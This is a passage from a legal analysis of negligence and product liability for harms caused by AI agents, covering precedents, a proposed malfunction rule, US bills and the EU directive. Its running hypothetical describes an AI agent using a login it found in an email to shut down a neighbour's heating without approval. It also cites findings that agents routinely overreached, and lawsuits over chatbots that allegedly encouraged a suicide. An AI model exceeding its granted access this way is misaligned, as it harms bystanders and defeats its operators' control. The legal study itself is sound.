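Sometimes none of these precautions reduces the risk enough. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that negligence law fails in these cases because courts applying it examine how carefully a company carries on an activity and cannot condemn the decision to carry it on at all. If current science cannot predict or prevent a model's harmful behaviour, a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution that the developer omitted.

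Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. *Lance v. Wyeth* supports him, since the court said that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid's remarks in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, also support him. Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk, though the club won because balls were so seldom hit out of the ground. Ramakrishnan adds that he found no AI developer defending a suit over its model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

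He is right that the law allows such a claim, but the precedents don't make it easy. He acknowledges that judges sometimes refuse to let a jury decide whether a whole activity is careless. The drug example also fits a general-purpose model poorly, because a model that is dangerous when controlling a boiler may be harmless and valuable as a translator. Usually the company will have a less burdensome alternative to keeping the model off the market, such as delaying the release, restricting access or leaving out the tools that let the model act. A claimant who names one of these has a better chance than one who argues that the company should never have released the model.

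The claim is strongest when the possible harm is enormous. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Reduction in expected harm compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | – |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion |
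| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $800 million |

Under Hand's formula, reasonable care requires the comprehensive programme, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. Even then the developer imposes an expected loss of $200 million on other people. If the release is worth less than that, reasonable care means not releasing the model. The calculation depends on the estimate of a 0.1% risk, which for a real model would be largely guesswork.

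### Custom, company promises and statutes

When the figures are uncertain, courts look at what others in the same business do. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the forecasts of bad weather. According to the Southern District of New York's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), their owner insisted that it had no duty, "statutory or otherwise", to carry radios.

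The tug owner lost at trial and again on appeal in *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice. But "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, he wrote, so the courts must decide in the end what care requires. More narrowly, he found no settled custom about radios. Some tugs carried them and others did not, so a court could simply say that the more careful owners were right.

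The narrower reason suits AI well. Developers differ in what they test and in what they let an agent do by default, so the clinic can point to the most careful of them and argue that the others were too slow. A defendant can reply that its rival's precaution was experimental or suited a different product. If every developer let its agents use any login they found, the clinic could still win, but it would have to persuade the jury that the whole industry had lagged. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Following them is good evidence of care but isn't conclusive.

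Most leading developers also publish safety frameworks describing what they will test for and how they will respond to the results. A company's own policy does not set the legal standard, because that would punish companies for holding themselves to high standards. But a jury may hear that a company broke its own rule, and may infer that the precaution was feasible and that the company thought it worth taking. The frameworks would be of limited use to the clinic because they mainly cover catastrophes. Ramakrishnan observes that most of the evaluation work developers have disclosed concerns cybersecurity, biological weapons and models' autonomy.

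The new state laws on frontier AI have the same limitation. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. A claimant may want to argue that a company was negligent because it broke one of these laws. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat a breach of statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, but only if the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm she suffered.

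The clinic would probably fail that test in California. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Spoiled medicine and one sick patient are far below that threshold. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the Act, so the clinic also could not sue under it directly. Anyone who relied on Illinois's SB 315 would likewise have to show that the injury was of the kind the legislature meant to prevent.

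These laws may still help claimants indirectly. A published framework shows what a company knew how to do, and an incident report may show when it learned of a danger. In SB 53's findings, the legislature states that public safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, and claimants are likely to cite that language. Complying with these laws gives a developer only limited protection, because courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care, unless the legislature has said otherwise.

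### A professional standard for AI developers

Unlike tug owners, doctors have usually taken reasonable care when they followed an accepted practice of their profession, even if the jury in a malpractice case would have preferred another treatment. Some scholars have considered a similar rule for the people who build AI.

Chinmayi Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), argues that AI engineers should be a licensed profession that writes its own technical standards and polices its members. She blames bad systems largely on engineers who don't know how to build better ones or whose employers tell them not to. A licensed engineer could refuse to approve an untested agent, much as a structural engineer can refuse to approve a bridge.

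In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi explains that courts defer to professional custom where a service is essential, mistakes are dangerous and experts disagree about the right method. Software development may fit that description, but Choi doubts that AI work does yet, because society can still manage without it. He thinks strict liability may suit AI work better for now.

The main argument for a professional standard is that jurors are badly placed to judge technical choices years later. Fathom sympathises with the juror who must decide whether a company chose reasonable tests ten years earlier, when the field was messy and very young. Under the ordinary standard, that juror may condemn a choice that most experts would have made at the time. A professional standard would protect the company, and engineers would know in advance what they had to do.

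Yet a standard based on accepted practice would also let the AI industry set its own standard of care, which *The T.J. Hooper* did not let tug owners do. A few companies that compete to release models quickly would largely determine what counts as accepted practice. Medicine has licensing boards and a long record of patient outcomes, which give courts some reason to trust its customs. AI engineering has neither, and executives, not engineers, make many of its most important safety decisions, such as when to launch. The standard would also fit the property manager and the software firm badly, since neither trained the model.

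The ordinary standard of reasonable care is therefore the better choice for now. It already lets experts testify about what was feasible and usual when the company acted, which addresses much of the concern about hindsight. Courts have not always deferred even to doctors' customary practices. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court held eye specialists negligent for not testing a patient for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people under 40. The court relied on the Second Circuit's decision in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) and reasoned that the test was simple and cheap and could have saved the patient's sight.

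## Whether the malfunction itself can prove fault

The clinic has to prove that the AI company fell below whichever standard of care applies, and the company holds most of the evidence, including the training records, the test results and staff messages about them. American claimants can demand these documents before trial, in a process called discovery, but they then have to pay lawyers and experts to make sense of them.

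Suppose the patient who took the spoiled medicine has losses of $100,000 and would have a 60% chance of winning after a full investigation. Her claim is worth $60,000 on average, so if the investigation costs $70,000, she would lose money on average by suing, even though she would probably win. Ramakrishnan calls this the proof-of-breach problem. He expects that a claimant hurt by egregious conduct could usually find evidence of carelessness eventually. But the expense and uncertainty reduce what the defendant will offer to settle, and may stop some victims from suing.

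Experts may also be hard to find. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the independent organisations that test models. Many of these former employees probably still own shares in those companies, and their organisations rely on the companies' goodwill for access to models.

The model's opacity is less of an obstacle. Courts judge a carmaker by its policies, release decisions and accident rates, and Ramakrishnan thinks they can judge a developer the same way. They don't need to explain how a model's weights produced an act, just as they don't need neuroscience to find a driver careless. But the clinic would have difficulty making this case because it doesn't have the developer's policies or accident rates.

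### Res ipsa loquitur

Long before AI, courts handled this problem with res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He couldn't show what anyone inside had done wrong, but his claim succeeded because barrels rarely fall out of warehouses when people handle them carefully.

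In its older form, the rule has two main conditions. The accident must be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without carelessness, and the defendant must have had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. The clinic cannot meet the second condition if it is read literally, because control was divided. The AI company ran the model, the software firm chose the agent's tools and permissions, and the manager set the agent's target and gave it access to her mailbox.

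Courts have not always read the control requirement literally. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand more than a day after the bottler had delivered it. California's highest court let the jury infer that the bottler had been careless, because the bottler controlled the bottle when any carelessness would have occurred and nobody appeared to have damaged it since. The clinic could similarly argue that only the AI company controlled the training and testing, and that nobody has altered the weights since. The company would reply that the firm's instructions and tools changed what the model did. Evidence that the same model also used logins it found in other firms' products would weaken that reply.

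In *Ybarra v. Spangard*, decided the same year, the same court allowed the inference against a whole group. A patient woke from an operation with an injured shoulder and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The case is a weak comparison for the clinic's claim against all three businesses. The patient was unconscious and in the care of one medical team, whereas the three businesses made separate choices, and the agent's log may show which of those choices mattered.

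Ramakrishnan has a more basic objection to the control test. Control does little to distinguish careless developers from careful ones, because both have the same control over how their models are trained.

The newer form, in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, doesn't require exclusive control. The jury may infer carelessness if accidents of that kind "ordinarily" happen because people or firms in the defendant's position were careless. The clinic would have to meet this test separately for each business. It has a fair argument against the software firm, since whoever sets up an agent that shuts down shared equipment without approval has usually given it too much freedom. The argument is weaker if the firm had blocked the agent from the plant controls. It is weaker still against the manager, who left a commercial agent to do the job it was sold for.

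The clinic needs the inference less against those two, because the agent's settings and log show directly what they allowed. It needs the inference most against the AI company, but there the word "ordinarily" is hard to apply. Jurors know from everyday life how barrels behave, but few of them know how often a carefully trained agent uses a stranger's login. The clinic may need an expert to tell them, which it was hoping to avoid by relying on the inference.

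Product liability has a parallel rule, usually called the malfunction doctrine. If a new kettle catches fire the first time someone uses it, many states let the jury infer that it was defective, even if the claimant can't identify the defect. The European Union's new product liability rules go further and presume a defect in some such cases. A claimant can use the American doctrine to show a defect but not carelessness, and it helps the clinic only if a court treats the model as a product.

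### A malfunction rule for negligence

Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a similar rule within negligence by making the newer form of res ipsa loquitur more specific. A claimant would show that the model had clearly malfunctioned, using one of the markers described earlier, such as conduct closely analogous to a crime. She could then put her case to the jury without expert testimony or any other evidence of breach.

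The proposal has a milder and a stronger version, which affect different burdens. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for a reasonable jury to decide in one's favour. If the claimant doesn't, the judge ends the case. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the jury can't decide after hearing all the evidence.

Under the milder version, the malfunction satisfies the burden of production on breach. The jury may find the AI company careless but doesn't have to, and the company can respond with its test records. Under the stronger version, the judge tells the jury to find for the clinic on breach unless the company shows that it probably took reasonable care. An undecided jury would then have to find against the company. A developer without testing records would have serious difficulty showing that it took reasonable care.

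Ramakrishnan describes both versions, but he argues only for the milder one when he sets out the doctrine at the end of his article. The claimant would still have to prove her injury and its cause.

Legal scholars have made similar proposals for ordinary products. In 1991 William Powers suggested replacing strict product liability with negligence, plus an inference or presumption of carelessness when a product departs from its maker's specifications. Ramakrishnan finds this plausible but doubts that it fits AI. A manufacturing defect is normally a flaw in a single item, such as a cracked bottle, whereas a flaw in a model is usually present in every copy. A cracked bottle shows that something went wrong in the factory, but a misbehaving model may be what its developer's training process was bound to produce, so the jury still has to decide whether that process was careless.

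### How strongly a malfunction points to carelessness

The proposal depends on a clear malfunction being strong, though not conclusive, evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan reasons that the developer either omitted a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. But a developer may also have tested as thoroughly as reasonable care required and still missed a rare behaviour, or may have found a small remaining risk that was worth taking.

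Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Imagine ten AI companies of equal size, three of them careless. As in the earlier worked example, a careless company's agents injure 20 people a year and a careful company's injure five. The probability that the company behind a given injury was careless is:

(0.3 × 20) ÷ (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5) = 6 ÷ 9.5 = 63%

The three careless companies account for 60 of the 95 injuries. That share depends heavily on how many injuries careful companies cause.

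| Injuries a year at each careful company (each careless company: 20) | Probability that the company behind an injury was careless | Probability that carelessness caused the injury |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 97% |
| 5 | 63% | 47% |
| 15 | 36% | 9% |

The last column is lower because a careless company's agents would have injured some people even if it had taken care. In the middle row, care would have prevented 15 of each careless company's 20 injuries, so carelessness caused 45 of the 95 total injuries, which is less than half. A victim could therefore show that the company was probably careless but not that its carelessness probably caused her injury. Courts sometimes relax the requirement to prove causation, as in *Zuchowicz*, but most readily when the evidence of carelessness is strong, and a 63% probability is not very strong.

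The answer also depends on how common carelessness is. If only one company in ten were careless, the 63% would fall to 31%.

A malfunction is good evidence of fault when careful developers' models almost never do the same thing. Shocking conduct often meets this test, but only because careful developers look hardest for it. A chatbot that readily encourages a child to kill himself probably belongs in the top row, since ordinary testing should reveal such a tendency. The heating case is harder to place because METR found that agents from several leading companies routinely overreached on hard tasks. Either the whole industry is careless or careful developers' agents overreach too. A jury may conclude that a whole industry has lagged, as *The T.J. Hooper* shows, but it can't tell from one shutdown which explanation is right.

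A rate would be more informative than a single accident. If the company's agents used logins they found ten times as often as its rivals' agents, the clinic would have a strong case. The company is the party most likely to have these figures, which is a good reason to adopt the milder version, because once the clinic can reach the jury, a company with favourable figures will want to produce them.

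The stronger version is harder to defend for behaviour that careful developers mostly can't prevent. In the bottom row, nearly two-thirds of the injuries come from careful companies, and any that couldn't prove they had been careful would still have to pay. Courts could reserve the stronger version for behaviour that standard tests reliably catch.

### Whether claimants would still investigate

A claimant who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less reason to look for it. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, argue that negligence claims reveal dangerous corporate conduct and damage the reputations of the companies responsible. Some empirical studies suggest that companies fear this damage more than the awards. Conor Dwyer Reynolds found evidence that claimants' investigations have helped start car recalls. If the clinic could win by proving only that the shutdown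 happened, the public might never learn what the AI company had failed to test.

Ramakrishnan replies that it is arguably wrong to make a victim whose claim is probably sound bear extra cost and risk for the public's benefit. He also expects claimants to keep investigating, because proof of outrageous conduct can bring punitive damages and, in practice, larger awards for pain and suffering.

He finds support in the first suits over chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI rushed its testing and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time to test the GPT-4o model. In another suit, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her, alleges that Microsoft approved the model's release knowing that OpenAI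 had cut its safety testing short.

These complaints support him only up to a point. The families had to allege some failure because negligence law currently requires proof of breach. The Raines, however, also claim under strict product liability, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, and they still chose to make OpenAI's conduct central to their case. But they made these allegations before discovery, presumably from information already outside the company. The complaints therefore don't show how hard claimants would look for new evidence if they could win without it.

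*Raine* also shows what a malfunction rule would leave in dispute. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and blames, among other things, Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of it. Even if a court presumed that OpenAI had been careless, the family would have to overcome its denial of causation. The misuse argument bears on whether ChatGPT malfunctioned at all.

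On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered *Raine* and about a dozen similar cases to proceed together, partly to deal with shared discovery, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he also paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned. No trial date, settlement or ruling on fault in *Raine* had come to light by mid-October 2026. In April a federal judge let a related suit by the estate of Adams's son continue alongside the state case, but he decided only that question, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

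Government suits, like private ones, can bring out internal documents, whatever rule of proof applies to injured people. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026.

The chatbot suits are also a poor guide to the heating case, because a dozen families can share the cost of examining one company's testing, and a child's death may lead to a very large award. The clinic would have to investigate alone to support a claim for some spoiled medicine. Without a malfunction rule it might not sue, and the public would learn nothing from its case either.

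## Product liability: whether the model was defective

The clinic may not have to prove carelessness if it can show that a defective product shut down the plant. But it would first have to persuade a court that an AI model, or the building software that contains it, is a product.

### Product or service

Product liability developed around objects such as cars, water heaters and chairs. The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Electricity and similar things also count when they are distributed and used in much the same way as objects. Services do not count, so a customer who gets bad advice from a heating consultant has to prove that the consultant was careless. Courts also generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products.

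The best-known ruling on an AI system is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming attached to chatbots that played *Game of Thrones* characters on an app called Character A.I. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service rather than a product and that the First Amendment protected what the chatbots wrote.

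Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the chatbots' human mannerisms and the lack of an age check or a way for users to exclude indecent content. She drew the distinction partly from a 2022 case in which a Lyft driver hit someone, allegedly because Lyft's app had distracted him. A Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product because the complaint was about how it worked, not the information in it.

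At that stage, Judge Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, which left the First Amendment question open. Ramakrishnan says the ruling held that such chatbots are products, but a claim based only on what a chatbot wrote might fail Judge Conway's test. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appellate court is unlikely to review her reasoning.

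Courts disagree about other software too. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's app is a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed product liability claims over some features of social media platforms. A California state judge held the same year that such platforms are not products, but let negligence claims proceed. Ramakrishnan considers it unsettled whether AI models are products.

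The clinic is in a stronger position than Garcia was, because its complaint is about an agent that switched off machinery rather than about words. The software firm sells the same building-management program to many customers, much as a company might sell thermostats. The AI company has a better argument that it provides a service, because it never hands over the model. Its servers receive requests from the firm's software and send back answers. But the Restatement allows courts to treat electricity as a product, even though customers don't receive the power station.

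California's highest court extended strict product liability to bystanders in 1969, and Florida's did so in 1976, so it doesn't matter that the clinic bought nothing.

### Why a malfunction is usually a defect in design

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. It has a design defect if the maker built it as intended but the design is not reasonably safe. It can also be defective because it lacks adequate instructions or warnings. The type of defect matters because most states impose strict liability for manufacturing defects, however careful the maker was, whereas the usual tests for design and warnings are close to negligence.

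Ramakrishnan thinks a model's malfunction probably isn't a manufacturing defect, because every copy of the model has the same flaw. A manufacturing defect might exist if a copying error corrupted the weights on one of the AI company's servers and only the agents running on that server shut down plants.

The clinic could try to argue that the model has a manufacturing defect, even though every copy has the same flaw. If a bottler uses a bad batch of glass, thousands of bottles have a manufacturing defect because none of them meets the specification. An AI company may likewise publish rules for its model's behaviour, and a model that uses a stranger's login breaks them in every copy. If a court accepted this argument, the clinic would not need to show that anyone could have made a better model. But the comparison is imperfect because a bottler knows how to make glass that meets its specification,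 whereas no developer can yet make a model that always follows its rules. The argument would make developers strictly liable for nearly every malfunction, and a court may be unwilling to extend liability that far just by reclassifying the defect.

### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The property manager would surely say she did not expect a heating tool to cut off her neighbours, so the clinic's case looks strong.

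Some courts restrict this test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's highest court reserved it for cases in which ordinary users can tell from everyday experience how safely the product should perform. The AI company would argue that jurors have no everyday experience of how an agent should treat a login it finds in an email. The clinic would answer that jurors know a heating tool should not turn off the neighbours' heating.

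The test can also go wrong when the victim is not the consumer. Ramakrishnan cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which someone turned a manufacturer's fertiliser into a weapon. A federal appeals court rejected the victims' claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. In the heating case the manager and the clinic expected the same thing, but their expectations might have differed if the manager had chosen the agent because the software firm advertised it as ruthless about savings.

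The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. Under the standard California instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the claimant must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The jury must then find for the claimant unless the defendant proves that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what the safer design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

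In the earlier worked example, requiring agents to ask before leaving their task cost $3 million a year and prevented $6 million of harm. An agent sold without that step would therefore probably fail the risk-utility test, and its maker would probably fail the test for reasonable care. The important difference between the two claims is the burden of proof. If a California court treated the model as a product, the AI company would have to justify its design, and an undecided jury would have to find against it. That is close to the stronger malfunction rule that scholars have proposed for negligence. In states that follow the Restatement (Third), the claimant must instead prove that the maker could have adopted a reasonable alternative design.

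### A reasonable alternative to learned behaviour

The alternative design for a power saw might be the same saw with a guard, which an engineer can build and demonstrate to a jury. Engineers also designed parts of an AI agent in the ordinary way, but its developer produced the rest of its behaviour by training.

| Change the clinic could propose | Is it a change in design? | What would be hard to prove |
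|---|---|---|
| A person must approve any step outside the agent's task | Yes | That the person would have read the request |
| The agent has no access to the plant controls | Yes | Little, unless the firm had already blocked access and the agent got round it |
| The agent's standing instructions forbid using logins it finds | Yes | That the model would have obeyed |
| Training penalises harm to neighbours | Probably | That the retrained model would behave better and still do its work |
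| The AI company tests the model for longer | Doubtful | What the company would have changed afterwards |

To prove that different training would have worked, the clinic's expert might have to retrain the model, which would be extremely expensive even if the AI company gave her everything she needed. A competitor's model would be more practical evidence. If a rival was already selling a model that did the same work at a similar price but used found logins a tenth as often, the clinic could point to it as a safer design.

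The AI company's own next model is less useful as evidence. Federal courts do not admit later safety improvements to prove that an earlier product was defective, although they may admit them if the company denies that they were feasible. Even if admitted, OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra show only that better behaviour on the company's own test was feasible by September 2026, not that it was feasible when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

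Causation is also hard to prove, because retraining usually makes a behaviour rarer without eliminating it. Suppose different training would have cost $1 million a year and cut injuries from 20 to 12. At $400,000 per injury, it would have prevented $3.2 million of harm, so a jury could find the existing design defective. But each of the 20 victims would have had only a 40% chance of escaping injury with the different training. Unless the court relaxed the ordinary rule of causation, all 20 would lose, even though the defect caused eight of the injuries.

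Ramakrishnan's more basic objection is that training is an automated search in which weights are "discovered rather than designed". If a developer wrote a faultless system prompt but tested too little, its failure was in testing. A jury told to consider the cost of "an alternative design" would be confused, or would consider testing only indirectly. Under the negligence instruction, the jury would directly consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

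### Warning of a behaviour nobody has identified

A maker normally has to warn only of risks that it knew about or should have known about, so a developer is generally not liable for failing to warn of a behaviour that no reasonable developer would have identified.

That protects developers less than it seems to, because a useful warning can be fairly general. The AI company did not need to foresee the engineer's email to warn that the agent may use any password it can read. If it had never tested the agent with heavy machinery, it could have told customers so, because a developer knows which tests it has not run even if it cannot list its model's undiscovered behaviours.

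The failure-to-warn claim in *Garcia* survived because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. Judge Conway explained that, under Florida law, a claimant who never read the product's warning label cannot succeed on such a claim. The clinic had no label to read, so it would have to show that somebody else would have acted on a better warning. The software firm's engineers would have been more likely than the manager to read one, because they had to study the AI company's documentation to build the product.

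### What the product framework leaves out

Ramakrishnan is open to product liability for AI but thinks it can only supplement negligence, because it covers only products that someone has sold or distributed commercially. Suppose the AI company had used its agent to run its own offices, and the agent had shut down the same plant. The clinic would have suffered the same loss, but the company would not have sold or distributed the agent, so product liability would not apply. He reaches the same conclusion when a thief steals a model's weights, when a developer gives an outside expert a copy to test, and when a developer publishes the weights without a commercial motive. Negligence could cover all of these cases.

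Courts could stretch the idea of distribution to include free releases. But everyone in the chain of distribution is normally liable for a defective product, so a hobbyist who built a free app on a free model could then be liable for the model's defects along with its developer.

His second concern is that the framework focuses on the finished product, when the fault may lie in how the developer released or supervised it. Suppose the AI company's software flags suspicious activity for its staff to review, and a reviewer ignores an alert about the heating agent. The model's design may be reasonable, and the failure is the reviewer's. If a second AI model reviews the alerts instead, the court has to decide whether that model is part of the product the company sold, which may depend on technical details unrelated to fairness.

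The clinic could usually sue for negligence as well, but a jury that found the model's design was not defective might find it harder to conclude that the company was negligent. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court reasoned that if the design of a car was not defective, its maker could not have been negligent in designing it.

Ramakrishnan's last concern is that product liability still reflects its origins in protecting consumers, even though bystanders can now sue. A maker's customers and its potential victims often want different things. A building manager might prefer an agent that finds every saving and rarely interrupts her for approval, while the neighbours would prefer one that asks first. A court that judged the agent mainly by what its buyers wanted would undervalue the neighbours' safety. Negligence, by contrast, requires the developer to consider everyone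 it might foreseeably hurt.

### The case for treating models as products

Ramakrishnan calls Catherine Sharkey of New York University probably the most prominent defender of product liability for AI. He quotes her 2024 article *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, which argues that claimants can rely on the choices developers make, from "cleaning training data to testing models". On this view, a lawyer can cite poor testing to help show that the product was defective. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the framework would sometimes distort how much those choices matter.

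Mark Geistfeld, who leads the drafting of the American Law Institute's Principles on AI, developed a related idea for self-driving cars in a 2017 article. Every car of a given model runs the same software, so he would judge the design by how safely the whole fleet drives. This approach suits AI agents well. The clinic's expert could compare how often agents built on different models exceed their authority, even though she could not explain why the agent opened one old email. Ramakrishnan's own criticism relies on Geistfeld's work on product liability's neglect of bystanders.

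The reasons for strict product liability also apply to much of the AI industry. A California appeals court listed them in *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021): the seller may be able to make the product safer or press its manufacturer to do so, it may be the only business the victim can reach, and it can spread the cost of injuries. An AI company that sells to thousands of businesses can improve the product's safety and spread the cost of injuries much better than the clinic can.

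In the heating case, these arguments are stronger than Ramakrishnan's objections, because the AI company and the software firm both sold something, and the most obvious complaint is about a design that let the agent switch off machinery without approval. His objections are much stronger for the intrusion at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not sold the agents responsible to anyone.

### The AI LEAD Act

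Congress could settle whether AI systems are products. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would treat them as products and let people sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for designing a system carelessly, giving careless instructions or warnings, breaking an express promise about the system, or selling it in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse.

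The Senate bill defines "design" to include the choice of training data, training and testing, which addresses much of Ramakrishnan's worry that jurors would overlook that process. The definition also covers "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not avoid a design claim by showing that it never chose the behaviour. But the clinic would also find it harder to call a malfunction a manufacturing defect.

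The bill is less clear about fault. A claimant who alleges careless design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake Andersson, points out that the bill does not define that phrase. The Restatement makes a similar exception for very dangerous products with little social value, but a general-purpose model is probably too useful to qualify. The bill would also let a jury infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened.

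Under the bill, a developer that sold a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". The clinic would prefer this ground because it appears to impose true strict liability. But the bill does not define "unreasonably dangerous" either, and the clause that requires proof of a reasonable alternative uses the same phrase. The AI company could therefore argue that the clinic must still prove a reasonable alternative. If a court agreed, this ground would often differ little from the ordinary test for defective design.

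The bill would help the clinic with its lost income, because the bill's definition of harm includes financial injury. But the clinic may be unable to sue, because the enforcement section allows claims by individuals, classes of individuals and government lawyers, and does not mention companies. Other sections include companies among possible claimants and refer to harm to businesses, so the omission may be a drafting mistake.

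The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections. It would cover any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm had happened earlier. It has made little progress. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists the last action as the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and PolicyRisk showed no roll-call votes at the end of August 2026.

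Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a later Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. Hawley has since introduced a bill that would make developers liable for hacking by AI agents if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. That standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability. On October 7, 2026, a House Democrat released a draft meant to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, as Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

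### The European Union's new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that first reach the EU market after December 8, 2026, and the previous directive, from 1985, continues to govern older ones. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the new rules into national law.

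Suppose the clinic is in Helsinki and the software firm first sells its agent in January 2027. The patient can claim for her illness under the new rules, but the clinic can recover almost nothing. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes a company. Even a doctor who owned the clinic personally could not recover the price of the medicine, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The week's lost income is also excluded, because the directive covers financial loss only when it results from injury or from damage to property or data it protects.

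The clinic would have to rely on national law instead, which usually means proving fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made this easier, partly by presuming causation in some cases. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

#### The test of defect

Under the new directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Because "a person" includes the patient as well as the manager, the test avoids much of the American difficulty with bystanders. The patient also doesn't have to prove a reasonable alternative design, although a court could still consider one.

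Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the effect of connecting the product to other products, and any ability it has to keep learning. They would therefore consider the agent's ability to reach the plant controls. A product is not defective merely because its maker or a competitor later sells a better one.

A maker normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update that was within its control. A maker has control for as long as it can supply updates. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers could therefore be liable for a fault it introduced in an update, or for a known danger it failed to correct.

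#### Evidence and presumptions

Many European countries have nothing as extensive as American discovery. The directive requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. If the AI company disclosed thousands of pages of training logs, the court could order it to present them in a form the patient could understand.

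The patient must normally prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. But the court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use caused the damage. The directive does not define "obvious malfunction". The agent's shutdown of a neighbour's heating looks like one, but the software firm could reply that the agent lowered the bill as instructed.

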